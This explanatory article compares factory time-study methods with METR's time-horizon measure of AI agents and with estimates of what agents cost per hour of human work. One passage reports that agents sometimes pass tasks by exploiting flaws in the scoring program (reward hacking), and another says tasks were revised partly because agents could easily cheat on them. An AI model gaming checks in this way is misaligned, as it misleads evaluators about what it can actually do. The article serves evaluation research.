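# Measuring AI agent work in human hours and costs, and what the measurements say about automation

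## How human work came to be measured in time and money

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Researchers and companies often describe what an agent can do by how long a person would need for the same work. They may report that an agent can handle tasks that take a skilled programmer two hours, or that a company's agents did several years' worth of human work in a month. They also compare what the agent costs to run with what the person would earn. Forecasters use both the time and cost figures to estimate how soon AI could take over whole occupations.

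Factory engineers began measuring work in hours systematically in the late nineteenth century, because they had to set piece rates, plan production and quote prices. They developed two main techniques. In a time study, an engineer times each step of a task to set how long the task should take. In work sampling, an observer notes what people are doing at random moments and estimates from the counts how they divide their time. Factories and hospitals still use both, and a century of debate about their errors applies almost directly to measuring the work of AI agents.

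### Time study

Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, began timing jobs at the Midvale Steel Company. Until then, anyone who needed a price for a new job looked up how long similar jobs had taken and guessed. Taylor found it simpler to time the parts of jobs separately and add them up, since the same parts recur in many jobs. He created a department that set piecework prices this way. At about the same time, Frank Gilbreth, a building contractor, was studying how bricklayers moved. He and Lillian Gilbreth later filmed people at work next to a timing device. The introduction to Gilbreth's *Applied Motion Study* presents the films as a way to improve a craft and to teach the best practice elsewhere. The Gilbreths sorted all manual work into 17 basic motions, which they called "therbligs", roughly "Gilbreth" backwards. Taylor mainly wanted to know how long a job should take, while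 the Gilbreths looked for motions that a worker could drop. Later engineers studied the motions first and then timed the job.

*Motion and Time Study* (Pigage and Tucker, 1954), a guide for managers and unions, sets out the procedure. The engineer first settles the method by finding out how people do the job now, questioning every step, removing the ones nobody can justify, and writing down the rest in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. In one example, a worker drills a pin hole in a small part, and the job description even includes the speed of the drill, 1,200 turns a minute, and the height of the wooden crates under the supply boxes.

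Next the engineer splits the job into elements, each with a clear start and end. The engineer puts hand work and machine work in separate elements because the worker controls the pace of the hand work only. Elements under 0.04 minutes (about two and a half seconds) are too short to time with an ordinary stopwatch.

The engineer then timed the three elements of the drilling job. The watch read 0.06, 0.11 and 0.31 minutes at the end of each, so the elements took 0.06, 0.05 and 0.20 minutes. Over ten pieces, the first element took between 0.05 and 0.08 minutes, with an average of 0.063. Pigage and Tucker let the engineer discard an odd reading only with a note that the worker had departed from the method on that piece, so a time that merely looked too long had to stay in.

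The average comes from one worker, who may be quick or slow. The engineer therefore rates the worker's pace against the pace expected of a qualified person, with 1.0 as normal, and multiplies the observed time by the rating. A fast worker's rating is above 1.0, which lengthens the time because a worker at normal pace would take longer. Engineers call the result the normal time.

Nobody keeps up a measured pace all day, however. People rest and wait for materials, so the last step adds an allowance for personal needs, fatigue and unavoidable delays. The whole calculation is:

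standard time = observed time × rating × (1 + allowance)

Suppose a clerk processes a batch of forms in 40 minutes and the engineer judges the clerk's pace to be 10% above normal. The normal time is 40 × 1.1 = 44 minutes. With a 15% allowance, the standard time is 44 × 1.15 = 50.6 minutes. Two adjustments that were not measured with the stopwatch have made the standard time more than a quarter longer than the recorded time.

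A 15% allowance can mean 15% of the time spent working or 15% of the whole hour. The US Department of Labor, which required at least nine minutes of allowance in each hour, warned employers about the difference in *Fact Sheet #39D* (2008). With nine minutes of allowance, a worker produces for 51 minutes out of 60, so the correct multiplier is 60/51, or about 1.176. An employer who multiplied by 1.15 granted less than eight minutes an hour. *Choosing The Right Performance Rating Method* (Ahmad, Abu Bakar and colleagues, 2026), a review of how engineers judge pace, also counts the allowance as a share of the whole, and divides the normal time by one minus the allowance. This gives the clerk's batch a standard time of 51.8 minutes instead of 50.6.

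The fact sheet also shows how to turn a time into a price. Experienced workers in its example assemble 40 units in 25 minutes, or one every 37.5 seconds. An allowance of ten minutes an hour raises that to 45 seconds, or 80 units an hour. If the local wage for this work is $8.00 an hour, each unit pays ten cents. Employers used the method to set piece rates for workers with disabilities, whom the law allowed them to pay less than the minimum wage. The workers they timed had to be people without a disability that affected the job. If an employer had timed slower workers and arrived at 60 units an hour, each unit would have paid over 13 cents.

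Some engineers tried to do without the stopwatch by using predetermined motion time systems. In these systems, published tables give a time for each basic motion, such as reaching or grasping, and the engineer adds up the times for the motions a job requires. H. B. Maynard, G. J. Stegemerten and J. L. Schwab published the best-known system, Methods-Time Measurement, in 1948. Its unit is a hundred-thousandth of an hour, or 0.036 seconds. To develop it, they filmed factory workers at 16 frames a second and counted the frames each motion took. Three engineers rated the pace of every sequence during filming, and the developers kept only sequences on which the three closely agreed. People who use the tables don't have to rate workers' pace themselves, but the times in the tables still depend on those original ratings.

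The tables also cover only physical movement. Ahmad and colleagues judge that rating against such tables works well for structured, high-volume manual work but adapts poorly to tasks that vary or need complex thought. Most work that people now give to AI agents, such as programming and writing reports, involves tasks like these.

### Work sampling

Stopwatch studies suit repetitive jobs, but a nurse or an office manager may do forty different things in a day, and an observer with a stopwatch can follow only one worker at a time. Between the two world wars, L. H. C. Tippett, a British statistician who worked on cotton textiles, developed a cheaper method. The observer makes rounds at random times and records what each worker or machine is doing at that moment. If 60 out of 400 observations find people checking finished work, then checking takes about 15% of their time. American engineers called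 this the "ratio-delay" method and used it to measure how much of the day was spent on delays.

Since the observations are a random sample, ordinary statistics gives their error. If p is the share of observations that fall in a category and n is the number of observations, then:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.15 and n = 400, the standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85/400), or about 0.018. Statisticians usually quote a margin of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, a range that would contain the true share in about 95 out of 100 such studies. Here the margin is 3.5 percentage points, so the true share of time spent checking plausibly lies between 11.5% and 18.5%.

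The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many observations. To bring it down to 2 points, the observer needs 1.96² × 0.15 × 0.85/0.02², or about 1,225 observations, three times as many as before.

To turn a share into a time per task, the engineer also needs a count of what the workers produced. Suppose the 400 observations cover an employee's 40-hour week. Fifteen percent of that is six hours of checking, and if the employee checked 24 reports, each took 15 minutes on average. The sampling margin applies to this figure too, so the real average could be between 11.5 and 18.5 minutes. The individual times may also vary widely, since twenty short reports and four very long ones could give the same average.

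The formula assumes that the moments are random and the observations are independent. An observer who always comes by on the hour will miss whatever people do at half past, even after many rounds. Ten observations in the same five minutes give little more information than one. Adding observations also doesn't correct the errors that arise when an observer puts activities in the wrong category or when workers act busy because they hear the observer coming.

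### Sources of error

Rating is the weakest step in time study. Ahmad and colleagues note that observers can arrive at different standard times for the same task, and that a single observer may do so on different days. They describe the Westinghouse system, which dates from 1927. The analyst grades a worker's skill, effort, conditions and consistency in words, looks up a number for each, and adds the numbers to 1. Suppose two analysts watch the same clerk finish the same batch in 40 minutes, and both grade the conditions and consistency as average. One grades the clerk's skill and effort as "good", at the lower of the two levels in that grade, which gives a rating of 1.05. The other grades both as "excellent", at the higher level, which gives 1.21. With a 15% allowance, the first analyst sets a standard of 48.3 minutes and the second 55.7, entirely because they graded skill and effort differently.

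Engineers tried to eliminate the disagreement through training. In 1950 the Society for Advancement of Management produced silent films of 24 operations, three to a reel, as common benchmarks for pace. Periscope Film, which holds one of the reels, notes that they must run at exactly 960 frames a minute. At any other speed, the worker on screen would seem faster or slower, which would make the film useless as a benchmark.

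Observers agree better about time than about effort. When three observers analysed 12 jobs, their agreement was good on how long and how often workers lifted, pushed or gripped things, but only fair to moderate on how much force the workers used. Observers can also agree on totals while disagreeing about details. In an analysis of video recordings of industrial work, the observers' figures for the share of time spent on each of four activities differed by no more than 3.7% of the total time, but they classified 13% of the time differently when compared second by second. The totals were closer because many of the differences cancelled out. Such disagreement matters little for measuring how a shift divides up, but it would be a serious problem for timing a single step.

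People also change how they work when they are observed. Taylor complained of "soldiering", in which workers deliberately worked slowly so that employers would not learn how fast a job could be done. They had good reason to if the employer was likely to respond to a fast time by cutting the piece rate. Others speed up or drop their usual shortcuts when someone is watching. An observer can try to correct for this in the rating, but only by guessing how the person works when alone.

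Asking people to record their own time, instead of observing them, introduces different errors. McElwee, Cresswell and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing time and motion methods to study personnel time*, tested this with seven stockroom managers at health facilities in Senegal. Trained observers followed each manager for two days and noted the start and end of every activity to the nearest minute. At the end of each day, the manager filled in a timesheet for the same hours, with the observer available to explain the form.

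| | Observers' logs | Managers' timesheets |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of working day | 4 h 26 min | 5 h 40 min |
| Share of time waiting for clients | 36.3% | 5.3% |
| Share on stock other than family planning supplies | 47.0% | 65.7% |
| Share on family planning stock | 4.1% | 9.8% |

The managers reported a longer day than the observers had seen, and their reports omitted most of the waiting. Seven people are a small sample, but a gap of 31 points is far too large to put down to chance. The managers had little reason to lie, since the study was about the cost of a supply chain, not their own performance. Waiting is probably just hard to remember as something one did. Within productive time alone, the proportions from the two methods differed by at most 3.4 percentage points, and McElwee and colleagues concluded that timesheets were acceptable for measuring those proportions. Observation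 also cost 140% more than timesheets.

In the Senegal pilot, the observers' totals for each type of task came within five minutes of each other. They differed mainly on whether talking with a co-worker counted as productive. The researchers decided that it did. If they had decided otherwise, the managers would have been rated less productive for the same work.

Even with perfect timing and rating, a standard time holds for only one method, and Pigage and Tucker insisted that engineers must time a job again whenever the method changes. In one example, a simple block to hold a metal bracket freed both of a worker's hands for straightening it. The old time would then have been too generous, although the product was the same. They also noted that two people on the same job often differ in output because they use different methods, and that the less productive one may be working harder. So a figure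 for how long a job takes always refers to a particular method and a worker with particular training. This matters more for office work than it used to, because if people start to use AI tools for a task, the time they needed without those tools no longer shows how long the task takes.

### From workers to agents

An agent almost never works the way a person would. It may read a hundred files in a minute and then spend an hour on an error that a human colleague would have spotted at once. The time an agent takes is therefore a poor measure of a task's size, so researchers use human completion time, which is how long a qualified person takes to finish the task successfully. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by the human completion time of the tasks they can probably finish, and calls this measure the time horizon.

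Agent runtime and human-equivalent hours are easy to confuse with it. Agent runtime is the clock time that an agent spends working. Human-equivalent hours are the hours that a qualified person would have needed for the work that the agent finished to an accepted standard. If an agent takes ten minutes to finish a task that would take a qualified person two hours, it has done two human-equivalent hours. An agent that runs all night without producing anything usable has done zero human-equivalent hours.

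Language models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, with a higher price for tokens written than for tokens read. The inference cost of a task is the cost of running the model on it, which for an outside customer is usually the price of the tokens. As an invented example, if an agent reads 2 million tokens at $3 per million and writes 100,000 at $15 per million, the attempt costs $6.00 + $1.50 = $7.50.

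The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the task's standard. The cost per success is the total spent on all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. If ten attempts cost $7.50 each and six succeed, each success costs $75/6, or $12.50.

A person still has to find out which six they are. This costs almost nothing when the task is verifiable, meaning that someone can check the result quickly and mechanically, for instance by running software tests. Otherwise somebody has to read all ten, which at ten minutes each and $60 an hour costs $100, more than the agent did. Supervision time is all the time people spend instructing the agent, waiting for it, and checking, correcting and redoing its work. It includes interventions, in which a person steps in to correct or redirect the agent before it has finished.

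With these terms in hand, there are three questions to ask of any measurement of an agent's work.

The number of hours credited to an agent depends on which workers are timed, just as the Labor Department's piece rates depended on which workers the employer timed. A programmer who has maintained a piece of software for years may need 20 minutes to fix a fault that would take an equally able newcomer a day. An agent that fixes it could be credited with either 20 minutes or a day of work, depending on whose time is used. It also matters whether that time was measured or estimated.

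A drilled hole is finished when it fits the pin. Reports and software seldom have such a clear test, and code can pass every automatic check and still be unacceptable to any careful engineer. If the person's time includes polishing the work until a client is satisfied, while the agent only has to pass the tests, the two have not done the same task.

In Senegal, the uncounted hours were spent waiting for clients. With AI agents, they are likely to be the hours people spend supervising the agents, which is why METR has also made timed recordings of software developers at work. An agent can save its user two hours of writing but require most of that time for checking, and neither the human completion time nor the token bill would include the time spent checking.

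## METR's time horizon: agents rated by how long people take

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 because benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, gave little idea of what the models could do in practice. Scores were rising quickly, yet no model could reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that agents often had the skill for each step of a job but failed to string many steps together. Kwa and colleagues, in the paper of the same name, therefore proposed rating an agent by how long people take to do the tasks it has a 50% chance of completing. They timed skilled people on a set of software and reasoning tasks and found that these times were a good predictor of which tasks the models would complete.

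### From tasks to a curve

METR first builds a suite of tasks. Version 1.1, in use for most of 2026, has 228 tasks that take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. Sixty-six are very short, 157 come from a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks called HCAST, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems where the goal is to make a program perform as well as possible. A typical task is to implement a function or train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Each task has written instructions, a place to submit the result and a program that scores the result as a pass or a fail, so all of them are verifiable.

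METR then pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its results, these professionals have about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that each task usually gets about four attempts.

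METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. Suppose three engineers finish a task in 60, 90 and 150 minutes and a fourth gives up after six hours. The product of the three successful times is 810,000, whose cube root is about 93, so METR would record a human completion time of 93 minutes. The geometric mean gives less weight to one slow attempt than the ordinary average, which is 100 minutes here. It also suits a scale on which going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.

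Each agent then attempts every task, usually six to eight times. It runs inside a scaffold, software that gives the model its tools and returns the results of each action. METR limits the tokens and time the agent can use. Agents sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR looks for this "reward hacking" with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and human reviewers rescore the runs where they find it.

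The last step turns these passes and fails into a single number. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human completion time of the task. METR estimates h and β for each agent by finding the pair of values that makes the agent's actual passes and fails most probable. Related tasks each count for less in this fit, so a family of 16 has four times the weight of a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times.

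The formula is easier to read as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and solving (h / t)^β = 4 for t gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/β). The ratio of the two horizons therefore depends only on the slope, β.

### The slope of Claude Opus 4.6

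In February 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of 13.8. Since 4^(1/β) equals this ratio, β is ln 4 / ln 13.8, or about 0.53. At this slope, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by only about 30%. The curve predicts a 58% chance of success on an eight-hour task and 37% on a 40-hour one, but also a 4% chance of failure on a task that takes a person two minutes. If β were 1, the same 50% horizon would come with an 80% horizon of more than three and a half hours.

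Anyone who wants to leave an agent alone with important work would rather know its 99% horizon. Extending this curve to 99% gives about nine seconds, which mostly shows that the curve is unreliable at its ends. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken tasks could change the result.

On March 3 METR lowered the 50% figure for Opus 4.6 to 11 hours 59 minutes to correct a statistical mistake. The fitting procedure had penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow, and for a strong model a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Barry (2026), in a research note for METR, explained the mistake and looked for other choices that might matter as much.

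When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved the model's record. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. A logistic curve gives failure on very easy tasks almost no probability, so when a model fails a few of them, the fit has to flatten the whole curve to make those failures more likely. Other reasonable curves gave recent models 50% horizons up to 35% lower than METR's and 80% horizons up to twice as high.

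### Common misreadings

METR measures the horizon by how long the tasks take people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours, as many people assume. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. METR doesn't publish agents' runtimes because they depend on the scaffold and on the company running the model. The horizon also leaves out inference cost, which the philosopher Toby Ord has estimated per hour of human work.

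An agent with a 50% success rate on a group of tasks tends to pass some of them consistently and fail others consistently, rather than having even odds on each. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In their data, 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task were all passes or all fails, compared with the roughly 60% expected if repeated attempts were independent. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent. Six independent attempts at even odds would produce at least one success 98% of the time, but on about a third of the 90-minute to three-hour tasks, six attempts by GPT-5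 would probably all fail.

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR measures time horizons mainly on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can take over any job with an eight-hour day. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and have no program to score the result. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it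 judged their output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR holds people and agents to the same standard, which many comparisons don't, but that standard is passing an automatic check.

Human time may be the wrong measure in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian point to two attempts to extend the method beyond software. METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding videos, and Mertens and colleagues (2026) found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. One could still calculate a time horizon in hours from such data, but knowing how long a task takes people would not help much to predict whether the agent could do it.

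### Versions and published horizons

The original suite had 170 tasks, and the horizon of the best models on it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For version 1.1, released in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to different software for running the tests, which made only a small difference.

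The horizons of individual models changed more. The table gives the 50% horizon of six models, each with a 95% interval that METR obtains by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve each time. Only the figures for Opus 4.6 date from after the March correction, and that model's interval comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

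| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 | 95% interval, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32 to 106 min |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h |

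The new tasks lowered the time horizon estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. Among models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, or from less than fivefold growth a year to about sevenfold. Among models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in kind from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the earliest models' old results instead of retesting them. The four-month doubling time in press reports is roughly the figure for models since 2023, not the seven months in the original paper.

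By the spring of 2026, the best models passed most of the tasks. When an agent succeeds at nearly every task, few failures remain to show where its success rate falls to half, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

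METR responded with TH2, a new suite of much longer tasks, and published the results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is growth of about tenfold a year. This doubling time falls between version 1.1's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so the longer tasks show no sign of a slowdown. The hours themselves remain in doubt, however, because most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

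### Tasks that need judgment

A scoring program can check whether code runs, but not whether a research question was worth asking. Companies have also trained models heavily on work that a program can score, mainly by reinforcement learning, which has a model practise on problems and strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. A model trained this way might be much better at METR's original tasks than at the rest of a researcher's job.

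METR therefore added some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade in designing evaluations that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

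These results don't yet give a doubling time, because there are only a few such tasks and a grade such as "borderline above the bar" doesn't obviously convert into hours. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and longtime sceptic of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. OpenAI reported the same week that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, and people disagree about how to interpret that gap.

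### The human timings as a time study

Much of METR's procedure resembles a factory time study, but METR leaves out the two corrections that turned an observed time into a standard time. It doesn't rate each person's pace, which avoids arguments over whether a clerk's effort was "good" or "excellent" but makes the result depend on whom it hired. It also adds no allowance for rest and delays, and it asks people to hurry. With the 15% allowance used for the clerk's forms, an eight-hour task would take 9.2 hours of an ordinary working week.

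Timing several people on each task partly makes up for the missing rating. Barry estimated that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For a two-hour task, most people's times would fall between 40 minutes and six hours. Averaging narrows the range with the square root of the number of attempts, as in work sampling. With four successful attempts, the geometric mean would usually fall between about 1 hour 13 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes. That margin is wide by factory standards but matters less on a scale that runs from seconds to days.

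For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it relies on an expert's estimate. Barry checked such estimates on tasks that people later completed, and 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. Estimates are most common among the longest tasks, where errors matter most because those tasks decide the best models' scores. In version 1.1, people had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

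Random errors in the estimates would also inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks rated longest would tend to be those whose lengths METR overestimated. To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The result suggested that true 50% horizons at the frontier might be about 30% lower, although Barry could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. A cruder test, which counted every task above eight hours as exactly eight, lowered the horizons of recent models by only 10 to 15%.

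Dropping failed attempts has the opposite effect, lowering the estimate of how long a task takes people. A time study engineer could not throw out a reading just for being slow, but METR discards every failed attempt, and people who fail have often spent a long time on the task. In the example of the four engineers, if the one who gave up after six hours had finished at that moment, the geometric mean would have been 131 minutes instead of 93, about 40% more. An analyst writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

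The people METR times also come to each task without any background. For the software fault in the earlier example, METR would have recorded a time closer to the newcomer's day than to the maintainer's 20 minutes. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor, and expects its figures to overstate how long the same work would take an expert in their everyday job. A 12-hour horizon therefore represents considerably less than 12 hours of work by staff who know their employer's systems well, though it is closer to 12 hours for a client who would otherwise hire an outsider.

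### How far the estimates can move

Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these timing problems. About 15% of the suite is public, and when he left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop came from the five RE-Bench problems, on which it did far better than Opus 4.5, including one that it passed every time and Opus 4.5 never passed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, which could also have explained the drop. The model seems to be especially good at this type of problem.

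Errors in the human times affect doubling times less than horizons. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, including uncertainty from the small number of attempts and from tasks whose times were estimated, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed differed systematically in speed from the people one has in mind by as much as one person typically differs from another. If every human time is twice too long, every model's horizon is too, but the time between doublings stays the same.

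That reasoning fails if the error changes with task length. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have. Long tasks would then look too short, so the latest models' horizons would be too low compared with those of earlier models, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

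Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is only slightly harder for a model than one that takes a few minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

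Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve on tasks left out of the fitting, because a flexible curve will always fit the data it is fitted to better than a straight line. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four of them and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Their predictions were better than those of a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The best models of 2026 are well past the flat stretch, so their horizons changed less. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They point out that the curves are fitted without using release dates, so the method itself doesn't produce the trend.

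They also gave each model a general ability score, which doesn't depend on converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may be a good measure of the models' ability on these tasks even where its hours are wrong. We don't know whether that will hold for longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond 30 hours. It could level off again, and a model's horizon might then jump from one week to several after a fairly small improvement.

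Paying people to spend weeks on test problems is expensive, so some researchers would like to do without the timings. A method called BRIDGE infers how long a task would take people from how models perform on it. This could provide estimated human times for many benchmarks that nobody has timed, provided the relation between difficulty and time is known and difficulty rises steeply enough with time. It doesn't in the flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found, where tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for the models, so the models' results could hardly be used to distinguish them.

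## Toby Ord's estimates of what an agent costs per hour of human work

A long time horizon has little commercial value if the agent costs more than the person it would replace. METR's horizons don't show whether it does, because METR looks for the best result a model can achieve without trying to keep costs down. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord (2025) asked what an agent costs per hour of human work, and whether that rate is rising as horizons grow. He defined the hourly cost as the cost of running a model on a task as long as its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. Task length is measured by how long a person would take, so an agent that spends $10 on a task that takes a person two hours costs $5 an hour.

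### Reading an hourly rate from a cost curve

Ord first asked METR what it had spent on each model, but some of the totals included a lot of useless spending, because METR runs a model until more tokens stop improving its results, and sometimes far beyond that point. He instead used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which shows the time horizon each model reaches at each level of spending per task. Dividing the spending by the horizon gives an hourly cost for every point on a model's curve. The figures below are for an invented agent.

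| Budget per task | 50% time horizon | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10 min | $6.00 |
| $4 | 1 h | $4.00 |
| $20 | 2 h | $10.00 |
| $100 | 2 h 24 min | $41.67 |

Ord calls the point with the lowest hourly cost the sweet spot. For this agent it is near $4. Below the sweet spot, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, and above it, by less than 10%. Ord writes that diminishing returns begin exactly at the sweet spot, but strictly they begin earlier, because by that point the return on the next dollar has already fallen to the average return on all the dollars before it.

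Ord also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. The invented agent is close to saturation between $20 and $100, since spending five times as much lengthens its horizon by only 20%. Ord concedes that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but this one roughly matches where the curves appear to level off.

At their sweet spots, the models on METR's chart cost between $0.40 an hour (xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Ord found much higher rates on the longest tasks each model could manage. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the budget per task grew about 25-fold, from $10 to $240, while the horizon less than tripled. At its full horizon of an hour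 and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 for a task that an engineer would do for $180.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs at both the sweet spot and saturation, though the correlation at the sweet spot was weak. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, part of the growth in METR's horizons comes from spending that cannot keep rising, and companies won't be able to afford to use models for long tasks until some time after METR's chart shows that the models can do them.

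Ord listed several weaknesses in the data. The chart covers few models, and he compared cost with horizon instead of release date and did not calculate a trend line. Some curves jump at the end because the models gave their answers only at the last possible moment. The most serious problem is that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the costs of o1, an older, expensive model, so the true figures could be several times lower. A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest. The $350 rate for o3 is therefore the least reliable of these rates.

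### Budgets and actual spending

Even with correct prices, the chart would have another problem, because its horizontal axis shows the most that an agent may spend on any one task, and an agent usually spends far less. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view of the trend from Ord's, and a more detailed analysis on the same blog used METR's records of individual runs. When GPT-5 succeeded on tasks of one to two hours, the median run cost $1.29. On the chart, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

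The two figures differ because METR fits the horizon to results on tasks of all lengths. Successes on tasks of four hours or more raise the horizon, and the budget must be large enough to pay for them. Ord's method then divides this budget by a much shorter horizon. According to the Redwood analysis, this overstates the hourly cost of typical successful runs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

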